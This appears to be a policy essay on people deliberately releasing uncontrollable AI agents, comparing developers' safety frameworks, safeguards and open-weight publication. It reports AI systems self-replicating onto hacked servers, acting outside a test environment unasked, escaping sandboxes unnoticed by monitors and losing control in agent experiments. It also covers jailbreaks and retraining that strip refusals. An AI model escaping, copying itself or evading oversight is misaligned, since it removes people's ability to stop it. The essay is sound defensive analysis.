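Anthropic makes a weaker promise in the column for its own plans. It will collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by human insiders. This could reveal that an employee was preparing a release, but it would not stop a chief executive who was free to ignore the findings.

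Google is less concerned about insider misuse. It monitors for future risks, but judges that baseline controls "such as background checks and access restrictions" are effective for now and that it needs no further measures.

The two companies' positions are closer than those passages suggest. Google's judgement applies only to its misuse levels, which concern employees who might use a model for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Its recommendations on the security of weights are stricter. At the misuse levels, they may include a dedicated insider-risk team and identity checks for staff with sensitive access. At the first research level, they may include measures to prevent any one person from getting access alone. Google also reviews high-risk internal uses of models that reach its research and misalignment levels. Anthropic's recommendation takes effect only at a capability threshold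 that is at least as distant.

In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the people its ASL-3 security standard had to guard against. It argued in the changelog that the main risk with weapons came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to the total risk.

That argument applies to risks that grow with the number of people who have access, but not to deliberate release, where one person with a capable enough model might be sufficient. Background checks can reveal a criminal record or hidden ties to a foreign government, but they are unlikely to identify a trusted engineer who comes to believe, three years into the job, that the company's models deserve to be free.

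Colleagues may be best placed to notice such a person, so it matters who receives their reports. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and offers more than one recipient. If the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. Meta is developing a protocol under which every report will reach an internal governance team and the two executives who approve deployments, so it is a poor channel for a complaint about either executive.

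### Whom the frameworks bind

Critics of voluntary frameworks can argue, largely correctly, that a framework binds only the company that wrote it and that the company can rewrite it. The further claim that a framework affects customers only through the terms of use is too strong.

Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and has revised it eight times since September 2023, including five times in 2026. Most of the changes were small, and some tightened the rules. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

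The February 2026 rewrite was a bigger change. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version replaced that general commitment with narrower ones that depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic says that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it, but it has not committed to doing so.

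Anthropic's procedures make changes to its safety framework slower and more visible, but don't let outsiders block them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

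Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has not changed much, since it is also voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Legislation may do more. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a promise that began as voluntary may come to have legal consequences.

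A developer that runs the model itself has stronger tools than its terms of use for stopping customers from releasing an agent through its service. Google's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring, user verification and action against accounts. Anthropic promises to filter what its models read and write, exempting only trusted users, and its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy.

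The frameworks do not impose duties on customers. Neither Anthropic's nor Google's framework requires a business to keep a means of stopping its agents, name a person responsible for each one, or report an agent it can no longer control. A developer could put these conditions in a contract, so that a customer who ignored them would be in breach of it. Developers do not have this option with people who downloaded published weights or stole private ones, because those people never become customers.

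### The argument that one company cannot do it alone

The companies have a serious reply to the complaint that they promise too little, which is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and argues that if one careful company pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence over safety research and policy. Google similarly says that some of its own safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

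This argument fits deliberate release well in one respect, because a releaser needs only one sufficiently capable model and can choose the least protected. If Anthropic refused to serve long-running agents without a named owner, the releaser could try a competitor or download one of the open-weight models that have already copied themselves in tests. Anthropic would then lose honest customers and might not prevent the release.

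The argument is much weaker against inexpensive precautions that concern a company's own staff and servers. A competitor's carelessness does not make it harder for Google to require two people to approve access to its weights, or for OpenAI to switch off an agent that it can see has lost its owner. The argument also depends on the releaser having a good alternative, which is least likely when the company has the most capable model in the world. Anthropic accepts this, and commits to delay development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

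Comparisons with other companies' models can also lead to circular reasoning. Google may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, because launching its own would then add little risk. If every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' models to justify its own launch, and someone who wanted to release an autonomous AI would have several poorly protected models to choose from. Anthropic allows this kind of argument but makes it harder to use. When a comparison with other companies plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and the company promises to acknowledge when a model's risks are significant in absolute terms.

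Events in 2026 suggest that companies can do more alone than the argument implies. In August, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is too early to know whether Anthropic's pause will influence anyone else. The pause also restricts customers more than insiders, because staff may still have access to models the company has not released.

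Anthropic's chief executive does not think such steps are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can raise its rivals' safety standards by example, partly because job candidates tell the companies they turn down which safety practices attracted them elsewhere. But he also wants legislation that would apply to all frontier AI companies, though he considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. His proposal covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of progress.

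The outline's remaining element, embedded evaluators, is the most relevant to deliberate release. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator independent of the chief executive could notice preparations for a release that staff were afraid to report. To prevent the release, the evaluator would also need to be able to tell someone outside the company who had the power to intervene.

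## Are misuse safeguards or autonomy safeguards the right defence?

In a deliberate release, a person decides to set an AI loose, and the AI then acts on its own. Developers use misuse safeguards, such as refusals and account checks, against people who want to cause harm, and autonomy safeguards, such as limited permissions and monitoring, against harmful behaviour by the model itself. People who work on misuse may see release as an autonomy problem, because the danger starts when nobody is using the agent any more, while those who work on autonomy may see it as misuse, because the model only did what a user asked. A developer could therefore have good safeguards of both kinds but none designed for deliberate release.

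### Who intends the harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind separates misuse from misalignment. The distinction depends on which actor has bad intentions, because defences against people work differently from defences against an AI. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally uses, modifies or deploys an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. "Knowingly" is used broadly to cover harm whose cause lies in the model or its training, even if the model could not put that cause into words.

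Shah and colleagues also describe "mistakes", in which the AI does not know that its outputs will do harm, and "structural risks", which arise from interactions among many people and systems. They leave both outside the scope of their paper.

A release could count as misuse, misalignment or a mistake. Releasing an agent to run scams is misuse. Releasing one out of concern for its welfare falls outside the definition of misuse, but the agent might then knowingly cheat people to pay for its servers, which would be misalignment because the developer never intended it. Or it might do damage without realising, which would be a mistake. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary precautions, such as testing, deploying in stages and keeping AI out of settings where one error could be disastrous, to prevent most severe harm from mistakes. These precautions all need somebody in charge of the deployment.

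When a customer sends a request, the developer doesn't know the customer's motive or what the agent will do later, so it has to choose safeguards before it knows who intended any harm.

Shah and colleagues allow their categories to overlap. Their example is a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, and they advise developers to use defences from both areas in such cases. They add that some combinations may need defences of their own. Deliberate release is close to the reverse of their example, with a person recruiting a model, so the same advice should apply.

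Narrower definitions can miss a requested release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines self-replication as models making copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies self-replication, resource acquisition and resistance to shutdown as failures in which the agent hides that its goal has diverged from the intended one. *Sapien* (2026), which proposes software for checking what agents do, defines a rogue action as an inappropriate tool use that diverges from the user's intent. A copy that the user asked for meets none of these definitions. Excluding it is reasonable in software meant to protect a user from a hijacked agent, but a developer that relied on such software to prevent a release would get no warning when a user requested one.

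### How misuse safeguards work

Identity checks come first, when a customer opens an account or asks for access to a more powerful model. Shah and colleagues propose restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses. Someone who plans to release an autonomous AI can pass an identity check without lying, because it doesn't test their intentions, but the check makes them traceable. If the companies whose models ran MJ Rathbun had verified their customers, any of them that recognised its own traffic could have named the operator, and Scott Shambaugh would not have had to wait six days for an anonymous statement.

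Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. It changes the model's weights, so its effects go wherever the weights go. In the replication test by Air and colleagues, refusals more than halved GPT-5.4's success rate but made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6's. Even these results may overstate how well refusal training defends against deliberate release, because the models may have been refusing to carry out the break-in, a step that a releaser can skip by renting a server.

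Classifiers are separate checks on what goes into a model and what comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first check takes little computation and monitors the model's internal activity while it answers. If it flags anything suspicious, a stronger check evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The first check never refuses anything by itself, so it can be oversensitive. The whole system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found no single method that produced detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

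Deliberate release would be harder to detect with a classifier than a request for a nerve agent recipe. AISI suggests that developers may find it easier to defend against kinds of misuse that have few harmless counterparts. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for a nerve agent recipe, whereas engineers constantly ask for programs that restart themselves after a crash. If a service handled ten million exchanges a day and its release classifier flagged 0.05% of them, staff would have 5,000 to review every day, and perhaps none would come from someone attempting a release. Blocking them all automatically would mostly block honest customers.

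Effort can make safeguards much stronger, as those against biological misuse show. AISI tested these safeguards on two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a general way past the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours for the second's, about 40 times as long. AISI still found a general way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and safeguards in other areas were often much easier to get past. Those tests covered models released up to October 2025, so they do not contradict the later results from Cunningham and colleagues.

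In AISI's data, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the work developers put into them. Protection against release is therefore likely to remain weak until a developer works on it specifically.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that refusals and filters work best against a single harmful request and much less well when harm emerges from a long series of actions, a problem that better classifiers may not solve. They consider access controls and staged release more promising. Account monitoring can also help because it looks for patterns across many requests, and the developer can restrict a customer who repeatedly triggers alerts. But it may cover only one company's share of the work, as with MJ Rathbun.

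Protecting model weights does not fit neatly under either misuse or autonomy safeguards. It includes limiting how many people can access the files alone and making staff work through controlled interfaces. Google notes that these measures also protect against a model that tries to copy itself out, and generally help with both kinds of risk.

### How autonomy safeguards work

Developers use alignment training to try to give a model the goals they intended. People judge the model's behaviour, with help from other AI systems where the work is too difficult to judge unaided. Developers train the model on those judgements, then look for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly.

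"Alignment is not solved", according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of its own tests, a model acted outside its test environment without being asked and set off a security alert, although AISI reports that it did no damage. Alignment training is meant to prevent this sort of unwanted behaviour. Better alignment training might not prevent a deliberate release, because a human wants the agent to go beyond anyone's control.

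Limited permissions restrict what an agent can do regardless of its goals. Shah and colleagues recommend treating the model like an untrusted employee, with access only to what its task requires. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) provides some evidence that limiting access matters. In its experiments, agents lost control in 0% of runs unless their constraints were weakened and they were also able to take an unsafe action. When both conditions were present, the rate was 55%. Pressure to reach a goal made the problem worse but was not the main cause. In a further experiment across ten ordinary work settings, agents under pressure with both conditions present lost control in 62% of 250 runs.

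None of those runs involved a malicious user. Someone deliberately releasing an AI would create both conditions on purpose, by removing the constraints and granting the access. The results are therefore a reason for optimism about limited permissions only where someone other than the releaser sets them.

Monitoring usually means having one AI check another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes while planning them, or both. An alarm can then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

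This safeguard is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) also expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent.

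AISI also told models to escape simulated sandboxes (restricted test environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of one recent model's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The recent model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

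That percentage leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, about 16% of all runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. The monitor could have stopped at most another 20%, so the model's refusals prevented more attempts than the monitor stopped. This result is unusually relevant to deliberate release because a human had asked the model to escape.

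Shutdown is the last resort, and it works only if someone knows the agent exists and still has the power to stop it. Copies of the agent make shutdown harder, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests showed.

### What works on each route

| Safeguard | A: customer of a hosted model | B: downloaded weights | C: insider at the developer | D: stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Yes, if the developer requires them | Only if the host requires them | Vetting of staff | No |
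| Refusal training | Yes | Until someone trains it away | Yes, unless staff can use a less restricted version | Until someone trains it away |
| Classifiers | Yes | No; the releaser can leave them out | Only if they cover internal tools | No |
| Account monitoring | Yes, for use of this developer's service | No | Only if the developer logs staff use | No |
| Protection of weights | Keeps the model itself in the developer's hands | No; the weights are public | Yes | Yes, before the theft |
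| Alignment training | Yes, if it covers requests for release | Until someone trains it away | Yes, unless the insider can retrain the model | Until someone trains it away |
| Limited permissions | Partly; the customer chooses many of them | No; the releaser chooses them | Yes, if the insider cannot change them | No; the thief chooses them |
| Monitoring of actions | Yes, for whatever passes through the service | No | Yes, if someone else runs the monitor | No |
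| Shutdown | The developer can withdraw the model | Only the owner of the machines | The developer, until a copy leaves its systems | Only the owner of the machines |

On routes B and D, almost all the remaining safeguards are inside the model, where the releaser can alter them. AISI notes that people who hold a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained-in refusals.

The insider column depends almost entirely on whether safeguards built for customers also apply to staff. Anthropic recognises this and recommends that developers of the most capable models account for internal tools that are less restricted than the public product.

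### One request, followed through

Suppose a customer of an online service asks an agent to set up a copy of itself that nobody can switch off. The agent can copy its instructions, its memory, and the program that connects it to its tools, but not the developer's model, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. The copy must then either keep using the developer's model over the internet or run on a different model whose weights anyone can download.

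An identity check would already have told the developer who the customer was. It probably wouldn't have stopped the customer from opening the account, but a customer who insisted on anonymity might have gone elsewhere.

Refusal training and classifiers are most likely to work when a customer openly asks for software that even the customer cannot stop. Such a request stands out because very few people want this, although many want software that keeps running when a server fails. If the customer never mentions wanting unstoppable software, the model receives only a series of ordinary technical tasks, and account monitoring is more likely to detect their purpose.

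Next the agent needs a server. Limited permissions could stop it from spending money or opening accounts without approval, but here the customer would approve. A restriction helps only if the developer imposes it on every customer or the cloud provider makes its own checks.

While the agent installs the copy, a monitor can read each of its actions. A monitor instructed to check whether the agent is following the user's wishes will find nothing wrong. If it is instead instructed to check whether anyone will still be able to stop the copy, it may detect that the agent is creating passwords that no human will hold. It could then block the action and alert the developer's staff.

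The customer might instead destroy the passwords later, when the developer would not see it. If the copy still uses the developer's model, however, the developer can withdraw access at any time, and somebody must keep paying for the account the copy needs. If the copy runs on downloaded weights, the developer can no longer intervene once the installation is complete.

If the releaser starts with downloaded weights, the developer has no account to check and no requests to read. The model may refuse, but the releaser can train the refusal away or find a version with it already removed. The releaser also decides which permissions the agent gets and whether anything monitors it. A cloud provider could still ask for identification or turn off the machine, unless the releaser owns the hardware.

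A releaser who can manage a server can set up the agent by hand and destroy the password without telling the model, even on the hosted route. Teaching a model to refuse requests for release therefore covers only part of the problem. The model would also have to stop working if it later discovered that nobody could stop it.

### Misuse, autonomy or both

People who would treat release as misuse argue that it starts with a human decision and that the agent is much harder to stop afterwards, so it makes sense to focus on the person. Misuse safeguards have also improved measurably where developers have worked on them, while agents are becoming harder to monitor.

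A releaser who means no harm is a difficult case for this position, but a developer could forbid customers from launching an agent that nobody can stop, whatever their reasons. Its staff would then need to establish only what the customer did. The position is less useful on routes B and D, where the releaser may never deal with the developer.

The case for treating release as an autonomy problem is that the harm no longer depends on the person who released the agent. People the agent later defrauds lose their money whatever the releaser's motives were. Responders also have to do much the same thing whether someone released the agent, it escaped or its owner died. They have to find it and cut off its money and computers. Hugging Face had to respond to the July break-in before it knew whose agent was responsible.

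Developers can also test autonomy safeguards in a way that does not depend on where a harmful goal came from. In what Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation, testers instruct or retrain a model to attempt harm and see whether the safeguards around it hold. A releaser might do the same to a model, but one who runs the model can also switch off the safeguards, which the testers cannot do.

A developer could require both kinds of safeguard and also train its models to refuse to become ownerless. Such a model could still work unattended for days. It would refuse only to remove the last person's ability to stop it, and it would stop if it found that nobody had that ability. Shah and colleagues suggest training models to check with the user before important and irreversible actions. Giving up all control is irreversible, but checking with the user would not prevent this when the user wants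 it. The developer would therefore have to make sure users could not override the refusal.

The rule would cause some trouble for honest customers. A hospital may want a system that keeps running when any one server fails, and a model that applies the rule poorly might mistake this for a release, even though the hospital's administrators can still turn the whole system off. Lying is a more serious problem, because a releaser can claim to hold a password that no longer exists and the model may be unable to check. This is one reason to keep account monitoring and the developer's power to withdraw the model.

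Some people may also worry about training models to overrule their users. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that fabricates opinion polls to get its plan for a city adopted, because it believes the residents would agree if they knew better. A model that deceived its users to protect human control would be dangerous in a similar way. The rule should therefore permit the model to refuse and stop, but not encourage it to trick the user or seize control of anything.

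With those limits, requiring both kinds of safeguard seems clearly better for hosted models than relying on either alone, because misuse safeguards can catch open requests and monitoring can catch some that look ordinary. For downloaded or stolen weights, the benefit depends on whether the model can still refuse after further training.

### Whether obedience helps a releaser

Safety researchers generally want AI systems to do what people intend, and a releaser could take advantage of that. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue more generally that an AI that reliably pursues human goals will also pursue the goals of malicious humans, who would have less use for an AI they cannot direct. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are discussing a hypothetical AI far better than humans at virtually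 all intellectual work, but they think the same trade-off may exist in a milder form today.

The argument is only partly right about deliberate release. A releaser may need the agent to be obedient during setup, and one who wants it to earn money or spread a message needs it to stick to that task afterwards. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are mainly concerned with people who want to use an AI to gain power and must therefore keep control of it, whereas a releaser intends to give up control. Someone who just wants an AI to be free may be content with whatever it does next, so a disobedient model could suit them. Making models less obedient would deny releasers some help, but it would also make every model harder to correct.

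An obedient agent follows its user's instructions and accepts correction from people. These normally go together, but they conflict when a user asks for the agent's release, because the user is telling it to put itself beyond correction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe an aligned system, as a first approximation, as one that tries to do what its "designers/users" want, but in a release the designers and the user may want opposite things. A developer can train its model to follow instructions unless they conflict with accepting human correction. This fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view that alignment need not, in principle, increase the risk of misuse.

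Such a rule would protect less against an insider. If it required the model to accept correction from the developer in particular, a chief executive who wanted to release an agent could claim to be the developer. A better rule would require that some human remain able to stop the agent, whoever gives the order. Even then, an insider with enough access could retrain the model.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend control methods and good governance partly because neither relies on the model having the right goals. A developer that hosts its model can leave it obedient in most respects and still cut off an agent that no longer has an owner. Once a releaser has the weights, having made the model less obedient helps little, because the releaser can train it to obey.

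## What does a developer owe when it publishes model weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of its power to stop someone from releasing an agent built on that model, so most of its duties to the public come before publication. It can monitor use and ban accounts only on its own servers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights the company published in August 2025, warns that determined attackers could retrain them and that OpenAI would have no way "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

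Developers lose more control over small models in one respect, because people can run them where no outsider would see. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, and the larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so nobody needs to rent a data centre to run either. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Stored as compactly as gpt-oss, at about four bits per parameter, its weights alone would fill 19 of those chips. Most people would have to rent that many, and a cloud provider might notice. A small model would, however, make a less capable agent.

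### How developers decide

Google normally recommends a minimum level of security for the weights of any model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. It can accept weaker security if it decides that the benefits of open release "outweigh the risks". This exception applies even at its highest level for AI research, where a model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI. Google otherwise recommends exceptional security at that level.

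The exception waives only the security requirement. Google must still find that its other safeguards leave an acceptable risk, and it acknowledges that publishing weights may let people remove any safeguard. Publishing a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks would therefore be hard to justify unless similar models were already public, which Google allows itself to consider. Google gives no method for weighing benefits against risks. It also has no capability level for autonomous replication, so a model that was good at copying itself but below every other level would count as acceptable without any weighing.

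Until April 2026, Meta's rule for models it rated "high" risk was "Do not release". It then changed the rule to "Deploy with mitigations". It also lowered the bar for a high rating, so the rule now covers more models. A model is now rated high if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas before it had to "uniquely enable" one.

Before publishing weights, Meta will train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable anyone could make it. It also checks whether its safeguards hold up against attackers who can retrain the model. If Meta applied this check literally, it would not publish a high-risk model until someone developed a safeguard that survives retraining. Some of Meta's example criteria are better suited to hosted models. One is that the model responds safely to at least 80% of the questions in a biology test, but a published model could meet that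 threshold at release and fail it a week later because someone had retrained it.

Meta mentions autonomous replication as one way an AI might escape containment, but lists it among "emerging" outcomes that need more research and sets no threshold for it. Meta also considers loss of control about equally likely however it deploys a model. This is plausible for accidents, since a model could escape from Meta's own servers, but much less plausible for deliberate release, because publishing the weights gives anyone who wants to release the model a copy that Meta cannot withdraw.

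OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show in more detail what a developer can do before publishing a model's weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually test the version they publish, although a serious attacker would alter it. They therefore altered the model themselves, as such an attacker would. They assumed the attacker could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

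OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its other abilities. They then trained one version in biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking contests. The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the others. The hacking version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level contests, and no model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its High threshold in both areas. It concluded that gpt-oss was also below the threshold and published the weights.

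OpenAI's framework also tracked a third risk, AI that improves itself. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain gpt-oss for self-improvement because the model was not close to the framework's threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that. OpenAI tested only the unmodified model on software engineering and AI research tasks. The model card lists no test of autonomous replication.

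That was defensible in August 2025, but another developer should not use the same reasoning now. Nine months later, the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself onto hacked servers in tests by Air and colleagues.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before publication (METR, 2025). It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also did not consider what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up heavily retrained gpt-oss and published the result for others to build on. This is a significant gap for deliberate release, because the releaser may get the model from someone with more money who modified it without bad intentions.

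Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before it published the weights. The model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) links the decision to worries that increasingly autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking.

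Maier calls Moonshot's account of this work frank and unusual for a model launch. The work concerned the ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Reducing a model's hacking ability, like OpenAI's cyber threshold, does little to stop someone who releases an AI on rented computers.

| Developer | How it decides on publication | Does it test altered versions? | Does it assess autonomous replication? |
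|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | May accept weaker security if benefits outweigh risks | It may consider whether people could disable the safeguards | No capability level for it |
| Meta, version 2 | Safeguards must reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | Yes, after further training in dangerous subjects | Named as an emerging concern; no threshold |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Published after worst-case tests | Yes, for biology and hacking | Not among the listed tests |
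| Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* | Published after cutting cyberattack material | It compared hacking scores with and without the material | The safety work Maier describes concerned exploits |

A developer could adapt OpenAI's method to deliberate release with few new techniques. It would train the model not to refuse, train it further on running servers and recovering from faults, and then measure how long an agent given a releaser's head start keeps running in a closed test network while staff try to shut it down. Without a test like this, a developer that publishes weights doesn't know how much it is helping a releaser.

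### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks its own model as a hostile user would and adjusts the weights until the attack stops working. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported protection that lasted through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then showed that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat it. A developer can train against only the attacks it thinks of, and once the weights are public, attackers have unlimited time to find others.

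Filtering the training data seems more promising, because an attacker then has to teach the model the dangerous material rather than unlock what it already knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text about biological threats from the data for some of them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Their unrelated abilities did not suffer.

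But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. This is a serious limitation for agents with a web browser, which can look up the information themselves.

OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way, and found that the two performed about equally well in biology. This is weak evidence against filtering, because a model can still learn plenty from half the data, and the two models may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that partial filtering achieves little.

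Moonshot's numbers are the most useful for thinking about autonomy. According to Constantin, Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33% on the hacking test. Training with the cyberattack material would have raised the score by 57.5 percentage points, and training without it still raised the score by 48, about five-sixths as much. Test points are only a rough measure of skill, but the model seems to have learned most of its new hacking ability from other training material.

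Another reason not to rely on Moonshot's filter is that it could not have removed anything from the model's initial training on large amounts of text. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after initial training, so the initial training was already finished. The company had also published K3's weights in July, so a person who wanted the missing hacking practice could add it to either model.

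In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model helped with 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When they bypassed its refusals without retraining it, the model helped with as many as 99.4%.

### Could a filter remove autonomy?

A biology filter works by finding texts about a particular subject, but no single subject covers autonomous replication. To replicate, an agent has to rent or break into a computer, move large files, install software, notice what went wrong and try again. A model learns to do these things from ordinary programming manuals, repair logs and practice at long tasks. Customers want the same skills, and Moonshot, which trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task, advertises the model's ability to carry out long coding projects. A filter thorough enough to prevent replication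 would also remove most of what makes the model useful to those customers.

A narrower filter could remove texts about stealing model weights, hiding from administrators or resisting shutdown. This might delay an agent that had to work these things out alone. But a releaser can put the same information in the agent's instructions, and O'Brien and colleagues' result suggests that the model would be able to use it. Filtering out stories about AIs that escape might make a model less inclined to try, but someone who releases an agent on purpose can give it that goal.

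Breaking into a well-defended server takes specialised knowledge, which Moonshot's partial success suggests a developer can reduce somewhat. But this is the kind of knowledge a releaser needs least, because a releaser can rent a server, and keeping it running takes only general competence. A developer should not tell the public that filtered data makes its model safe against deliberate release unless it has tested how well the filtered model can keep a rented server running.

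Developers might do better to use tamper-resistant training to preserve the model's refusal to run when no human can stop the agent than to make the model incapable. This refusal would cover a narrower range of behaviour than a ban on all harmful requests, so the developer could concentrate its effort. But Qi and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt that it would hold for long.

### Small steps and large totals

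Developers often justify publishing a model's weights by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little risk beyond that of models and tools already available. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier launches because OpenAI could do so little after publication. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but did not substantially advance what open models could do.

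Many developers can together raise a risk substantially, even if each sensibly asks what difference its own decision makes. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic release is 1%, and that each of ten publications raises it by a tenth of its current level. The first adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth about 0.24, so every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Together, they raise the yearly chance to 1% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6%.

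If the developers had agreed beforehand to a fixed limit of 1.5% on the yearly risk, the fifth publication would have broken it by raising the risk to 1.61%. Nobody can measure the real risk this precisely, but a developer can at least compare its model with what was public two years ago as well as with what came out last month.

The baseline can move even during a single assessment. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with one Chinese model, DeepSeek R1-0528. When two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found they were advanced enough that gpt-oss did not significantly change the state of the art. Its reasoning was correct by the standard it used, and the next developer could then add gpt-oss to the baseline.

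The objection that holding back one model achieves little when comparable models are available is largely right. It is a version of the companies' argument that one of them cannot do it alone. It also limits what the ten-step calculation can show, because the risk depends mostly on the best model that someone trying to release an autonomous AI can get. Publishing a model's weights adds to the risk only if the model is more capable than the others, cheaper, or easier to run unnoticed.

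A closed model with weak safeguards may be as useful as an open one to somebody who wants instructions for a weapon. It is less useful to somebody who wants to release an autonomous agent, because the closed model's developer can cut the agent off. A developer that publishes weights should therefore compare its model only with other open models, and should not justify publishing by pointing to a stronger closed one.

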